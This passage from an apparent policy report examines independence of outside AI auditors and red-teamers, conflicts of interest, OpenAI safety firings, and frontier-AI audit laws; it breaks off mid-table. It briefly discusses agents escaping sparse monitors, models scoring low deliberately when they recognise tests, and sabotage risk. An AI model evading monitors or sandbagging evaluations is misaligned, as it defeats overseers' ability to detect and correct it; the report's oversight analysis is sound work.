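METR could probably also afford the computing that developers now give it free. The computing OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation was worth $400,000, less than 1% of the new commitments. But METR can't buy access to an unreleased model, and a developer that pays METR nothing can still decide not to invite it back. Companies therefore have more influence over METR through access than through free computing.

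Donors may have preferences too. METR describes its purpose as studying whether developers "are on track to lose control" of AI agents, and people who fund that work are probably already worried. An organisation with such donors could come under pressure to find something alarming. METR hasn't been alarmist so far, as it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage from two of Anthropic's models was very low or low.

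Faculty, the AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will test safeguards for Anthropic and assess whether models behave in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays Faculty directly "given the importance and urgency", while the non-profits Anthropic is talking to plan to use their own funds. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

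A pooled fund would remove only some of Faculty's ties to Anthropic. In December 2025, Accenture set up a business group of about 30,000 people who would be trained to use Claude (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture*, 2025). Anthropic advertises the partnership to banks, life sciences companies and public bodies. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, Accenture would have a harder time selling projects built on it. Faculty's fee is likely to be small compared with Accenture's revenue from those projects, just as the audit fee was less than half of what Enron paid Andersen. NPR reports that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

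Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that after an unfavourable report, an auditor has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Accenture could lose much more than auditing work.

### Marking one's own work

Self-review means that an auditor judges work they did or helped to do. An auditor who designed a company's monitoring system would have to admit a mistake to report that it doesn't work. Even a scrupulous person finds that hard, and they may also overlook the same error they missed the first time.

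Goodfire is the clearest current example of the risk, because it would be judging its own repairs if it later assessed whether OpenAI's models were safe.

Milder threats to independence are harder to avoid. METR developed an early version of the idea that developers should tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, and many companies have since adopted policies based on it. If METR were asked whether such policies work at all, it would be judging an idea it helped to invent. Similarly, a reviewer who comments on a draft, as METR did with Anthropic's first sabotage report, ends up judging a text it helped to improve.

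Companies should be allowed to comment on audit reports because their comments make the reports better. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The advice auditors give companies also needs a limit. An auditor can safely tell a company that its argument has a gap, but once the auditor suggests how to fill it, a different person should judge the result.

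### A badge and a desk

Some experts think months inside a company will compromise an embedded assessor's judgement. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, and go to staff drinks on Friday night and enjoy them. The staff become "almost your friends", which makes them difficult to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that auditors come to share the company's outlook without anyone bribing or threatening them.

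Arthur Andersen's leniency toward Enron is a good argument for the view that working closely with a client compromises an auditor's independence. But nobody can tell how much of that leniency came from friendship and how much from the $52 million in fees, so the case doesn't show that proximity alone would have had the same effect.

The argument for deep access is that an auditor who stays outside depends on whatever the company sends. The Hugging Face investigators got a fuller set of data only after questioning how OpenAI had compiled the first. Chiodo wants auditors to talk to staff without becoming part of the staff, which is difficult to arrange when they work side by side.

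Dividing the audit team might help protect its independence. Some members could work on site, gathering evidence and learning how the company operates. Others would never meet the company's staff, and would write the conclusions from that evidence. If the on-site auditors had begun to accept the company's explanations too easily, their colleagues outside would see only explanations without supporting documents. This costs more, and the outside auditors will sometimes misunderstand what they read. Rotating the on-site auditors regularly is cheaper, but each new one needs weeks to learn how the company operates.

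At the moment, the risk that auditors know too little about a developer seems greater than the risk that they get too close to it, because few outsiders have had enough access to be captured. That could change if the same small group is still doing the audits in three years.

### Evidence the company selects

An auditor with no financial or personal ties to a company can still reach the conclusion the company wants if the company chooses what the auditor reads. All the non-public evidence that METR used in its first sabotage review came through Anthropic. That evidence may be accurate, but METR could not have considered any non-public document that Anthropic never mentioned.

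Comparing separate records reveals a missing item only if it left a trace elsewhere. Very often, an auditor can learn that something is missing only from somebody who knows about it.

Suppose ten employees know about a bad test result that isn't in the files, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to the auditors. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the employees become frightened and each one's chance falls to 1%, the auditors' chance of hearing about the result falls to about 10%. (In reality colleagues talk to each other, so they may all speak up or all stay silent.) Employees' uncertainty about what will happen to them if they talk is enough to cause this drop, even if the company hides nothing from the auditors.

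### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside team from METR and Redwood.

The three gave their accounts publicly the following week. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without giving any details or putting anything in writing. In a post quoted by The Indian Express'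 *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for spending months warning about the loss of an important way to monitor AI agents, which is to read their reasoning.

Wang's case appeared unrelated to METR. She wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

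OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a later statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, OpenAI said that an internal investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It didn't describe the breach, and said that it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

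In their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three asked the company to honour its promise of embedded assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models and keep up open dialogue between its own safety researchers and outside ones. OpenAI said it agreed. The three also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

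Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer may stay silent about what an employee did for good legal reasons or because it has something to hide. Mowshowitz says most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers because of the company's record. He concedes that "mishandling" could mean anything from a pretext to something no company could tolerate. METR, which presumably knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

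Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI did not end it, and METR was among the four assessors the company signed up in November.

The firings could discourage other employees from speaking openly to auditors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC. Even if OpenAI had an excellent reason to fire all three, an engineer who doesn't know the reason can see only that the people who dealt with METR lost their jobs. The engineer's safest course is to answer the auditor's questions briefly and volunteer nothing.

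OpenAI later chose to approve in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. Approved staff at least know they are allowed to talk, but the engineer who knows about a missing test result may not be on the list. A written rule would help more. It could state which subjects employees may discuss with a named assessor, and protect them from losing their jobs over an honest mistake about the limits. Companies could still punish someone who hands over trade secrets unrelated to the audit.

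### Conclusions nobody else can check

Confidential evidence makes an auditor's bias or honest mistakes harder to detect, though it doesn't itself cause bias. If an auditor accepts a weak explanation that is confidential, readers can't object to it because they never see it.

Chiodo and Edwards distrust Anthropic's right to remove material from evaluators' reports. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators let the company redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that anyone who reserves such a right in a first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects political and commercial considerations to determine what gets redacted.

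Chiodo goes too far, because an auditor who published everything would sometimes publish instructions for breaking into the company, and no developer would let that auditor in again. But Edwards identifies a real difficulty, since a company can call almost anything internal "proprietary". METR reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage reports and told readers whether it thought they were justified. A single reviewer can't do much more than that, and it works only if readers already trust METR.

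A second reader with the same access would be a better safeguard. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the full report go to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, with a shorter version for everyone else. A regulator that reads both versions can tell whether the public one is misleading. The board is a weaker check because it shares the company's interest in a favourable summary.

### Which remedies would work?

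Several remedies are on offer, and each leaves something untouched.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or government funding | The auditor's need to please whoever pays | The company's control over access, and its other business with the auditor |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Friendships that form during the audit |
| Cooling-off periods | Loyalty to a former employer, and hope of a job with the next one | Ties between people who never changed jobs |
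| Disclosure of ties | Readers' ignorance of a conflict | The conflict |
| A public overseer | Lenient work that nobody else can see | Political pressure on the overseer |

A pooled fund would be affordable. If ten developers each paid in $1 million a year, it could buy roughly ten AAL-2 audits a year at the low end of Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate. The difficulty is who runs it. If the developers sit on its board, they still choose the auditor. Government funding avoids this, but a government may want its national champions to look safe, or a company its critics favour to look dangerous. Scholl points to vaccines as a case where good evidence didn't protect the subject from politics.

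Scholl also sees a drawback to random assignment. Fathom, a non-profit, wants governments to license private auditors and let AI developers choose among them, because it believes competition will push auditors to improve their methods. Random assignment would remove that incentive, and Scholl expects auditors would then do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, shares some of this worry. He told CNBC that without government oversight, auditors might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers' favour.

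A possible compromise is to let auditors compete for a place in the pool and then assign them at random. Auditors that find more planted errors, or whose work holds up better in back-checks, would receive more assignments. They would still have a reason to improve, but whoever runs the draw would reward them, not the developer. This requires more than two or three qualified auditors per developer, so for now, choosing the back-checkers at random is more practical than choosing the auditors that way.

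Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between AI companies and auditors. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a strong reason to be agreeable, particularly since developers can pay more than non-profits. The drawback is that cooling-off periods can exclude people who recently worked for a developer, and they know best which records to ask for. A sensible version would keep them from judging their former employer but let them audit its competitors and brief their colleagues.

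Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort, and assessors can start immediately. METR promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove, and assessors who follow the AEF-1 standard answer a list of questions about theirs. But a reader who learns that an assessor has close friends at the company doesn't know how far to discount the report. Some readers will ignore the disclosure, and others will dismiss sound work because of it. Disclosure is most useful for letting other people decide that a particular assessor shouldn't have taken the job.

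Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which the United States created after Enron's collapse. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Of the five remedies, this one comes closest to dealing with leniency inside a confidential audit, provided that the overseer repeats some of the auditors' work. If it only checked their qualifications, it would be no better than the certification the rating agencies had.

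The overseer's power to punish auditors would be limited at first. If there were only five accredited auditors, withdrawing one's accreditation would remove a fifth of the field and interrupt its audits of other companies. The overseer might hesitate to do that, just as governments hesitate to close a large accounting firm. Smaller penalties, such as publishing each auditor's back-check results by name, would be easier to use.

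## Do laws and agreements require testing, auditing or both?

Most of the legal texts about outside assessors of frontier AI either require audits of a company's conduct or prepare for them, and few require anyone to attack a model. The first legally required audits in the United States won't start until 2028. The EU already requires developers to test their most capable models, but leaves them in charge of much of the testing. The table covers five laws, a bill and a voluntary agreement.

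| Text | Who must comply | New tests or checks of claims? | Who chooses the assessor | What becomes public | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Checks: a yearly audit of compliance | The developer | Audit results, under rules in the law | Law from January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state, and auditors who want its designation | Neither | Anyone who wants an audit | The state's criteria for designating auditors | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
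| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Neither, but it regulates people who do checks | Anyone who wants an audit | A register of auditors | January 1, 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Neither by outsiders | Nobody | The developer's own framework and reports | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Tests; the code adds outside testers | The developer | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk | Since August 2, 2025 |
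| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Large and very large developers | Checks: a yearly compliance audit and, for the largest, a continuing review of whether safeguards are adequate | The developer; the largest must use a licensed verifier | The compliance audit report, with redactions | First audits within a year of enactment |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Checks of whether controls work, possibly with tests | The company | No set report; findings go to a board committee | Since September 29, 2026 |

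### Auditing a company against its own promises

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it also requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call a significant step beyond those laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This duty starts on January 1, 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

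Developers write the safety frameworks that the law makes them follow, so much of the audit will consist of checking whether a company kept its own promises. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists subjects every framework must address, including risk assessment, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, but a company can address a subject without promising much about it.

Suppose one developer promises to have an outside red team test its models for biological misuse every three months, and to delay any release that scores above 50%. A competitor promises only to "consider appropriate testing". The first company misses one quarterly test, and its auditor reports a breach. The second runs a single weak test and passes its audit. A customer who looked only at the audit results would choose the second company, even though the first tests its models more thoroughly. The first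 company's lawyers would probably suggest vaguer wording at the next yearly update.

A compliance audit is still worth having because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company keeps even its specific promises. But a law that requires one also needs to set a minimum standard for the framework, or it will reward companies for promising less.

Under the Illinois law, the auditor's duty is to check compliance, though checking a particular promise may require a new test. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) files the audit under "testing requirement", so someone scanning the database would expect outsiders to test the models. The framework must also address "third-party evaluations", a vaguer term that could mean red-teaming, a review of the company's own tests, or both.

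Neither New York's law nor California's SB 53 requires independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes both as disclosure laws, under which developers assess their own risks and publish an account of how they manage them. A bill on the New York State Senate's website would add a "third party verifier", hired by the developer to check compliance with the developer's framework. The verifier's job would be much the same as the Illinois auditor's. The bill has gone to a committee.

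### California's rules for auditors

California is regulating auditors before it requires any audits. The governor approved two laws on September 9, 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states this explicitly. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

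An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the IVO might still hope the company will hire it again.

Developers have one reason to volunteer for an audit, which is that a favourable result could help them in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The possible benefit in court also gives developers a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

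SB 813 is unclear about which job an IVO does. It defines an IVO as an AI auditor with expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system, which sounds like someone who can work out what a model is capable of. But its final definition of an audit covers the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and assessing those takes different skills. In an earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly, the audit covered the AI system itself, either to check that it complied with the law or to assess it against a safety standard.

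The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029 nobody may sell or conduct one of these audits without registering. Auditors must give the company a signed report and can't retaliate against employee whistleblowers. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register.

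The legislature weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors moving to and from the companies they audit. A draft would have stopped auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so that rule would not stop an auditor from joining the company a week later. The law also bars auditors whose other interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which might cover some former employees.

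The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that a new Virginia law, HB 797, requires a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

### A duty to test

The EU AI Act contains the clearest testing duty of the texts in the table. Its Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, another term for red-teaming. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act doesn't require outside testers.

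The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models too, unless a model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or they search for an evaluator without finding one. Only a few dozen organisations work in the field, so developers may need the second exception fairly often.

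Signatories to the EU code must also assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they are following it, but they can do this themselves. The code therefore calls for outsiders to test the model but lets the company check its own conduct. Illinois takes roughly the opposite approach, with outsiders checking the company's conduct and the company testing its own model.

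A duty to test doesn't determine what a company does after a bad result. Suppose an outside team finds that a model helps novices plan a biological attack, and four days later the company releases the model with a new filter that nobody has tried to break. The company has met its duty to test, but only an audit could show whether it took the result seriously.

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen similarly says that outside testers can find problems before a release but "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants companies to have a duty to fix deficiencies, and evaluators to have channels for telling relevant outsiders about failed safety checks.

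The US government has so far asked for access to models but not required it. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to a model for 30 days before its release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that earlier drafts set 90 days. Thirty days include about 21 working days. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs 20, so the government would have to start at once.

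In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, which was still confidential. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the government uses that time to attack the model for weeks or to read the developer's test results.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make government testing compulsory. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the most powerful developers would have to submit models to a Department of Energy programme before selling them. The bill would take the choice of tester away from the developer, which none of the texts in the table does.

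### "Auditor or evaluator"

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not single out either testing or auditing. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. It has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside assessor, and a board committee that receives the reports.

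Under the Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". It seems a company could meet this commitment by hiring either a red team to try to get past its monitors or an accounting firm to read the monitoring policy and interview three managers. OpenAI's November pilot, which the company presented as part of its answer to the Accord, has four assessors doing quite different work.

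The words "as intended" are a bigger weakness because, as in Illinois, an outside assessor can fully approve a modest plan. Suppose a company designs a monitor to check 1% of its AI agents' sessions. If the monitor checks that 1% and raises the alarm whenever it should, the assessor can confirm that the controls are operating as intended, even though an agent that misbehaves once has a 99% chance of escaping notice.

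Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. The Accord leaves room for governments to turn the four layers into law later, so these early choices may last.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, and independent reviews of the assessors' own work. She also wants reports to state what the assessor left out, because customers may take a favourable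 report on a narrow question as an endorsement of the whole system.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would probably gain customers if companies had to use accredited assessors, which is a reason to be wary of Desai's remedy. But anyone can check her criticism by reading the commitment, which sets no qualifications. She proposes using accreditation "where appropriate" and concedes that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

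### Two kinds of check in one bill

The proposed FRONTIER Act deals more directly with the problem of weak frameworks than the other American texts do. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

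The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates a "compliance audit" from an "assessment", which covers the company's governance and safeguards as well as its framework. Other laws combine these two jobs. The distinction is similar to the one Homewood and colleagues make between compliance reviews and adequacy reviews.

A company's size would determine which checks it faces. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an annual compliance audit. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed IVO. The government would set minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days of enactment. A company that materially changed its framework would have to publish a justification within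 30 days, so it couldn't quietly replace a strict promise with a vague one.

The bill doesn't settle whether IVOs must test models. Applicants for a licence would submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and officials would later set minimum requirements for assessments. One IVO might attack each new model, while another might rely mainly on the developer's results. The CBS News headline *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* adds to the confusion because it refers to audits of models, while the bill uses "audit" to mean a check on a company's compliance.

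Developers would choose and pay their auditors, but neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that companies would publish the compliance audit with redactions, and that each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The bill would also override closely related state laws. The summary names those of California, New York and Illinois, so the Illinois audits might never begin if the bill passed soon.

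### The dispute over licensed verifiers

The idea of licensed private verifiers comes largely from Fathom, the non-profit that Andrew Freedman runs. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's law, and Fathom has welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no corporate donations, so it doesn't appear to be promoting the scheme on behalf of developers.

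Freedman first argues that AI is difficult to measure. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a member of Fathom in the Washington Examiner, argues that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. In a statement from Fathom (2026), Freedman adds that the technology moves faster than any law, so detailed rules will soon be out of date. He wants elected officials to set the goal and licensed verifiers to compete over how to measure it. Scholl quotes him as writing that this could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly likes the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't write technical standards into law.

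Freedman is right that a legislature shouldn't vote on how many attempts a model gets at each task. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't separate facts from political choices as fully as he hopes. Under the Act, verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and they can't settle that by testing.

Suppose two verifiers agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, an expected loss of 10 lives, and that it will probably save 50 lives by speeding up a medical treatment. One compares the numbers and approves the model. The other thinks avoiding a catastrophe should count for much more than the expected loss, and finds the safeguards inadequate. Their disagreement is about values. Federal rules could specify how verifiers should weigh the risk against the benefit, but then officials would be making the political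 choice in the middle of the technical work.

Scholl's main objection is that verifiers would compete for developers' business on speed and cost, much as the rating agencies competed for banks before 2008. Customers may not push for stricter checks. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire rules because their building might burn down. A company that buys access to an AI model bears only a small part of the harm if the model helps a terrorist, so it may prefer a verifier who lets new features through quickly.

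Scholl also thinks verifiers would have too little power. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed an older version of the idea, in which a private regulator could impose real penalties. Under Fathom's plan, Scholl says, a verifier's only serious threat is to drop the client and lose the income. Developers could also opt out of that plan. The FRONTIER Act would address part of this. The largest developers couldn't opt out, and verifiers would prescribe corrective action and could refer an emergency to the government.

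To discourage lenient verification, the bill would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to have acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to act. This is a good rule because it rewards verifiers for reporting problems in writing.

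Verification works badly if officials wait for a disaster to find out which verifiers are lenient. Suppose each client of a strict verifier has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each client of a lenient verifier has a 2% chance. If each verifier has three clients, the strict one has an 86% chance of seeing no catastrophe in five years (0.99^15), and the lenient one has a 74% chance (0.98^15). The lenient verifier would usually keep a clean record over that period even though its clients are twice as dangerous, and it could meanwhile win more clients by being quicker and cheaper.

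Officials would therefore also need to check verifiers' work by repeating some of it. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents, and Congress would get a yearly report on how independent the verifiers are, but neither measure would involve repeating a verifier's work. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

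## Should one organisation do both jobs?

Both sides agree that AI models need red-teaming and that developers' claims need auditing, but they disagree about who should employ the red-teamers. The red-teamers could work for a separate organisation that publishes its own results, or for the auditor. An auditor could also hire an independent red team for a particular job and remain responsible for the whole conclusion.

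### Why separate organisations might do better

Buck Shlegeris has doubts about combining the jobs, partly because of how an overall risk assessment is structured. A conclusion such as "this company's models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe" depends on a few broad claims. Each of those depends on narrower claims, which ultimately depend on individual facts, such as a test score or the share of sessions that a monitor checks. He calls this structure the "evidence tree".

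Shlegeris suspects that during the most dangerous period of AI development, outsiders should generate only a small part of the relevant facts, with companies reporting the rest. An analyst who writes the overall assessment will then work several levels above any single test and spend most of the time on facts from the company. The analyst needs the red team's results but gains little from being in the same organisation. For example, he doesn't think it would be particularly useful for penetration testers to work at the organisation that does the overall assessment.

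One test may matter little to the overall conclusion. In a hypothetical case where a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. An excellent new test that raises one claim to 99% raises the combined chance to only about 65%. The analyst might learn more by spending the same weeks on the other four claims.

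An organisation that does both jobs also has to review its own work. If its red team finds nothing wrong with a model, its auditors have to decide whether the team tried hard enough. If they decide it didn't, they have to criticise their colleagues in public and perhaps pay for another attack from the same budget. If the red team also sells the developer regular tests, a harsh audit could cost the organisation that income, much as a dispute over Enron's accounts could have cost Arthur Andersen its consulting fees.

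Readers might also be able to check less of the work. Some assessors withhold the company's evidence and others withhold their own test methods, but none of the thirteen projects in Shlegeris's table withholds both. An organisation that used both secret tests and confidential records could easily withhold both, and readers would then have to take all its findings on trust.

The argument from the evidence tree depends on outsiders generating only a small share of the facts. Shlegeris suspects this is the case but gives no estimate. If companies turn out to be unreliable about their own tests, outsiders will have to generate many more facts.

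### Why one organisation might do better

Brundage and colleagues don't think auditors can give much assurance if they mostly rely on what the company tells them. From AAL-2 upwards, they want auditors to base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. To get it, auditors would attack the model themselves and look for signs that it deliberately scores low when it recognises a test. An organisation that only reads documents couldn't do an AAL-2 audit by itself.

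Brundage and colleagues conclude that adversarial testing should be a core part of any audit that covers misuse or security. They draw partly on the experience of penetration testers, who search for unexpected weaknesses and combine several small ones into a serious attack. A checklist would miss many of these weaknesses.

A combined team can also follow up a lead quickly. In the invented audit, the developer reported that its model succeeded in 41% of runs, below its threshold of 50%. An auditor reading the transcripts might notice that the model often nearly succeeded before running out of attempts. A colleague with access to the model could give it more attempts that afternoon. A separate red team would first need a contract, a confidentiality agreement and a copy of the model, and the developer might release the model in the meantime.

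Another argument for combining the jobs is that people who have never attacked a model may not recognise a poor attack. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviewers who do no hands-on testing can't match a dedicated adversarial exercise at finding new ways to exploit a system. It also says that few experts combine skill at elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Separate testing and audit organisations would have to divide these experts between them.

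Some small firms already do both jobs. *Third-Party Evals*, a talk by Harmony Intelligence's chief executive about the company's first year, describes a company of four research engineers that works on evaluations, red-teaming and audit. Combining the jobs is efficient for a firm of that size, but four people can hardly form separate teams of testers and auditors.

Brundage and colleagues would accept subcontractors, as long as a lead auditor answers for the whole audit. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at organisations that test models, including Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to get some of this work. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though the co-authors' employers don't necessarily endorse it.

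### Reviewing an attack without repeating it

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI's researchers first retrained the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and hacking. METR (2025) reviewed this work using a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of an earlier experiment on another OpenAI model. METR and other outside reviewers then asked the researchers questions.

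OpenAI said it chose a review over independent tests because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run such tests.

METR's reviewers improved OpenAI's attack without making one of their own. They made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was for further checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test that seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would classify a model as highly capable. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran all the models again. Another recommendation was to train the model on material more like that test, and OpenAI added laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors.

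By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight recommendations and partly addressed a ninth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as highly capable. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't show them to METR. So although METR could help improve the attack, it couldn't check what result would have counted as dangerous.

The review was also narrow. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and it didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and asked for one cut, which removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

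The case is good evidence that a reviewer can find faults in an attack by reading about it, but much weaker evidence that auditors and red-teamers can be different people, because METR regularly tests models itself. An accountant who read the same transcripts might not have thought to ask for training data that resembled the test.

### An auditor who hires the attackers

An auditor who hires an independent red team gets new evidence without having to judge a colleague's work. Financial auditors do something similar when they need an actuary or a property valuer. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1210*, the American standard on hiring outside specialists, the auditor first assesses the specialist's qualifications, experience and reputation, and checks for ties to the company being audited. The auditor and the specialist then agree in writing what each will do.

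The agreement covers whether the specialist will test the company's own process or develop an independent estimate. The lead auditor in the invented audit would face the same choice. The red team could review the developer's prompts and tools, as METR did with OpenAI's experiments, or it could run its own attacks on the model and see whether it scores more than 41%.

When the specialist's report arrives, the auditor checks that the specialist did the agreed work and that the findings fit the other evidence. If the findings contradict the company's claim, more work is needed. If the specialist has ties to the company, the PCAOB requires the auditor either to make extra checks or to hire someone else. A lead auditor could apply this rule to a red team that has previously worked for the developer.

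The table applies each arrangement to the developer's elicitation, the part of the invented claim that records can't settle.

| Arrangement | Who attacks the model | Who judges whether the attack was good enough | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
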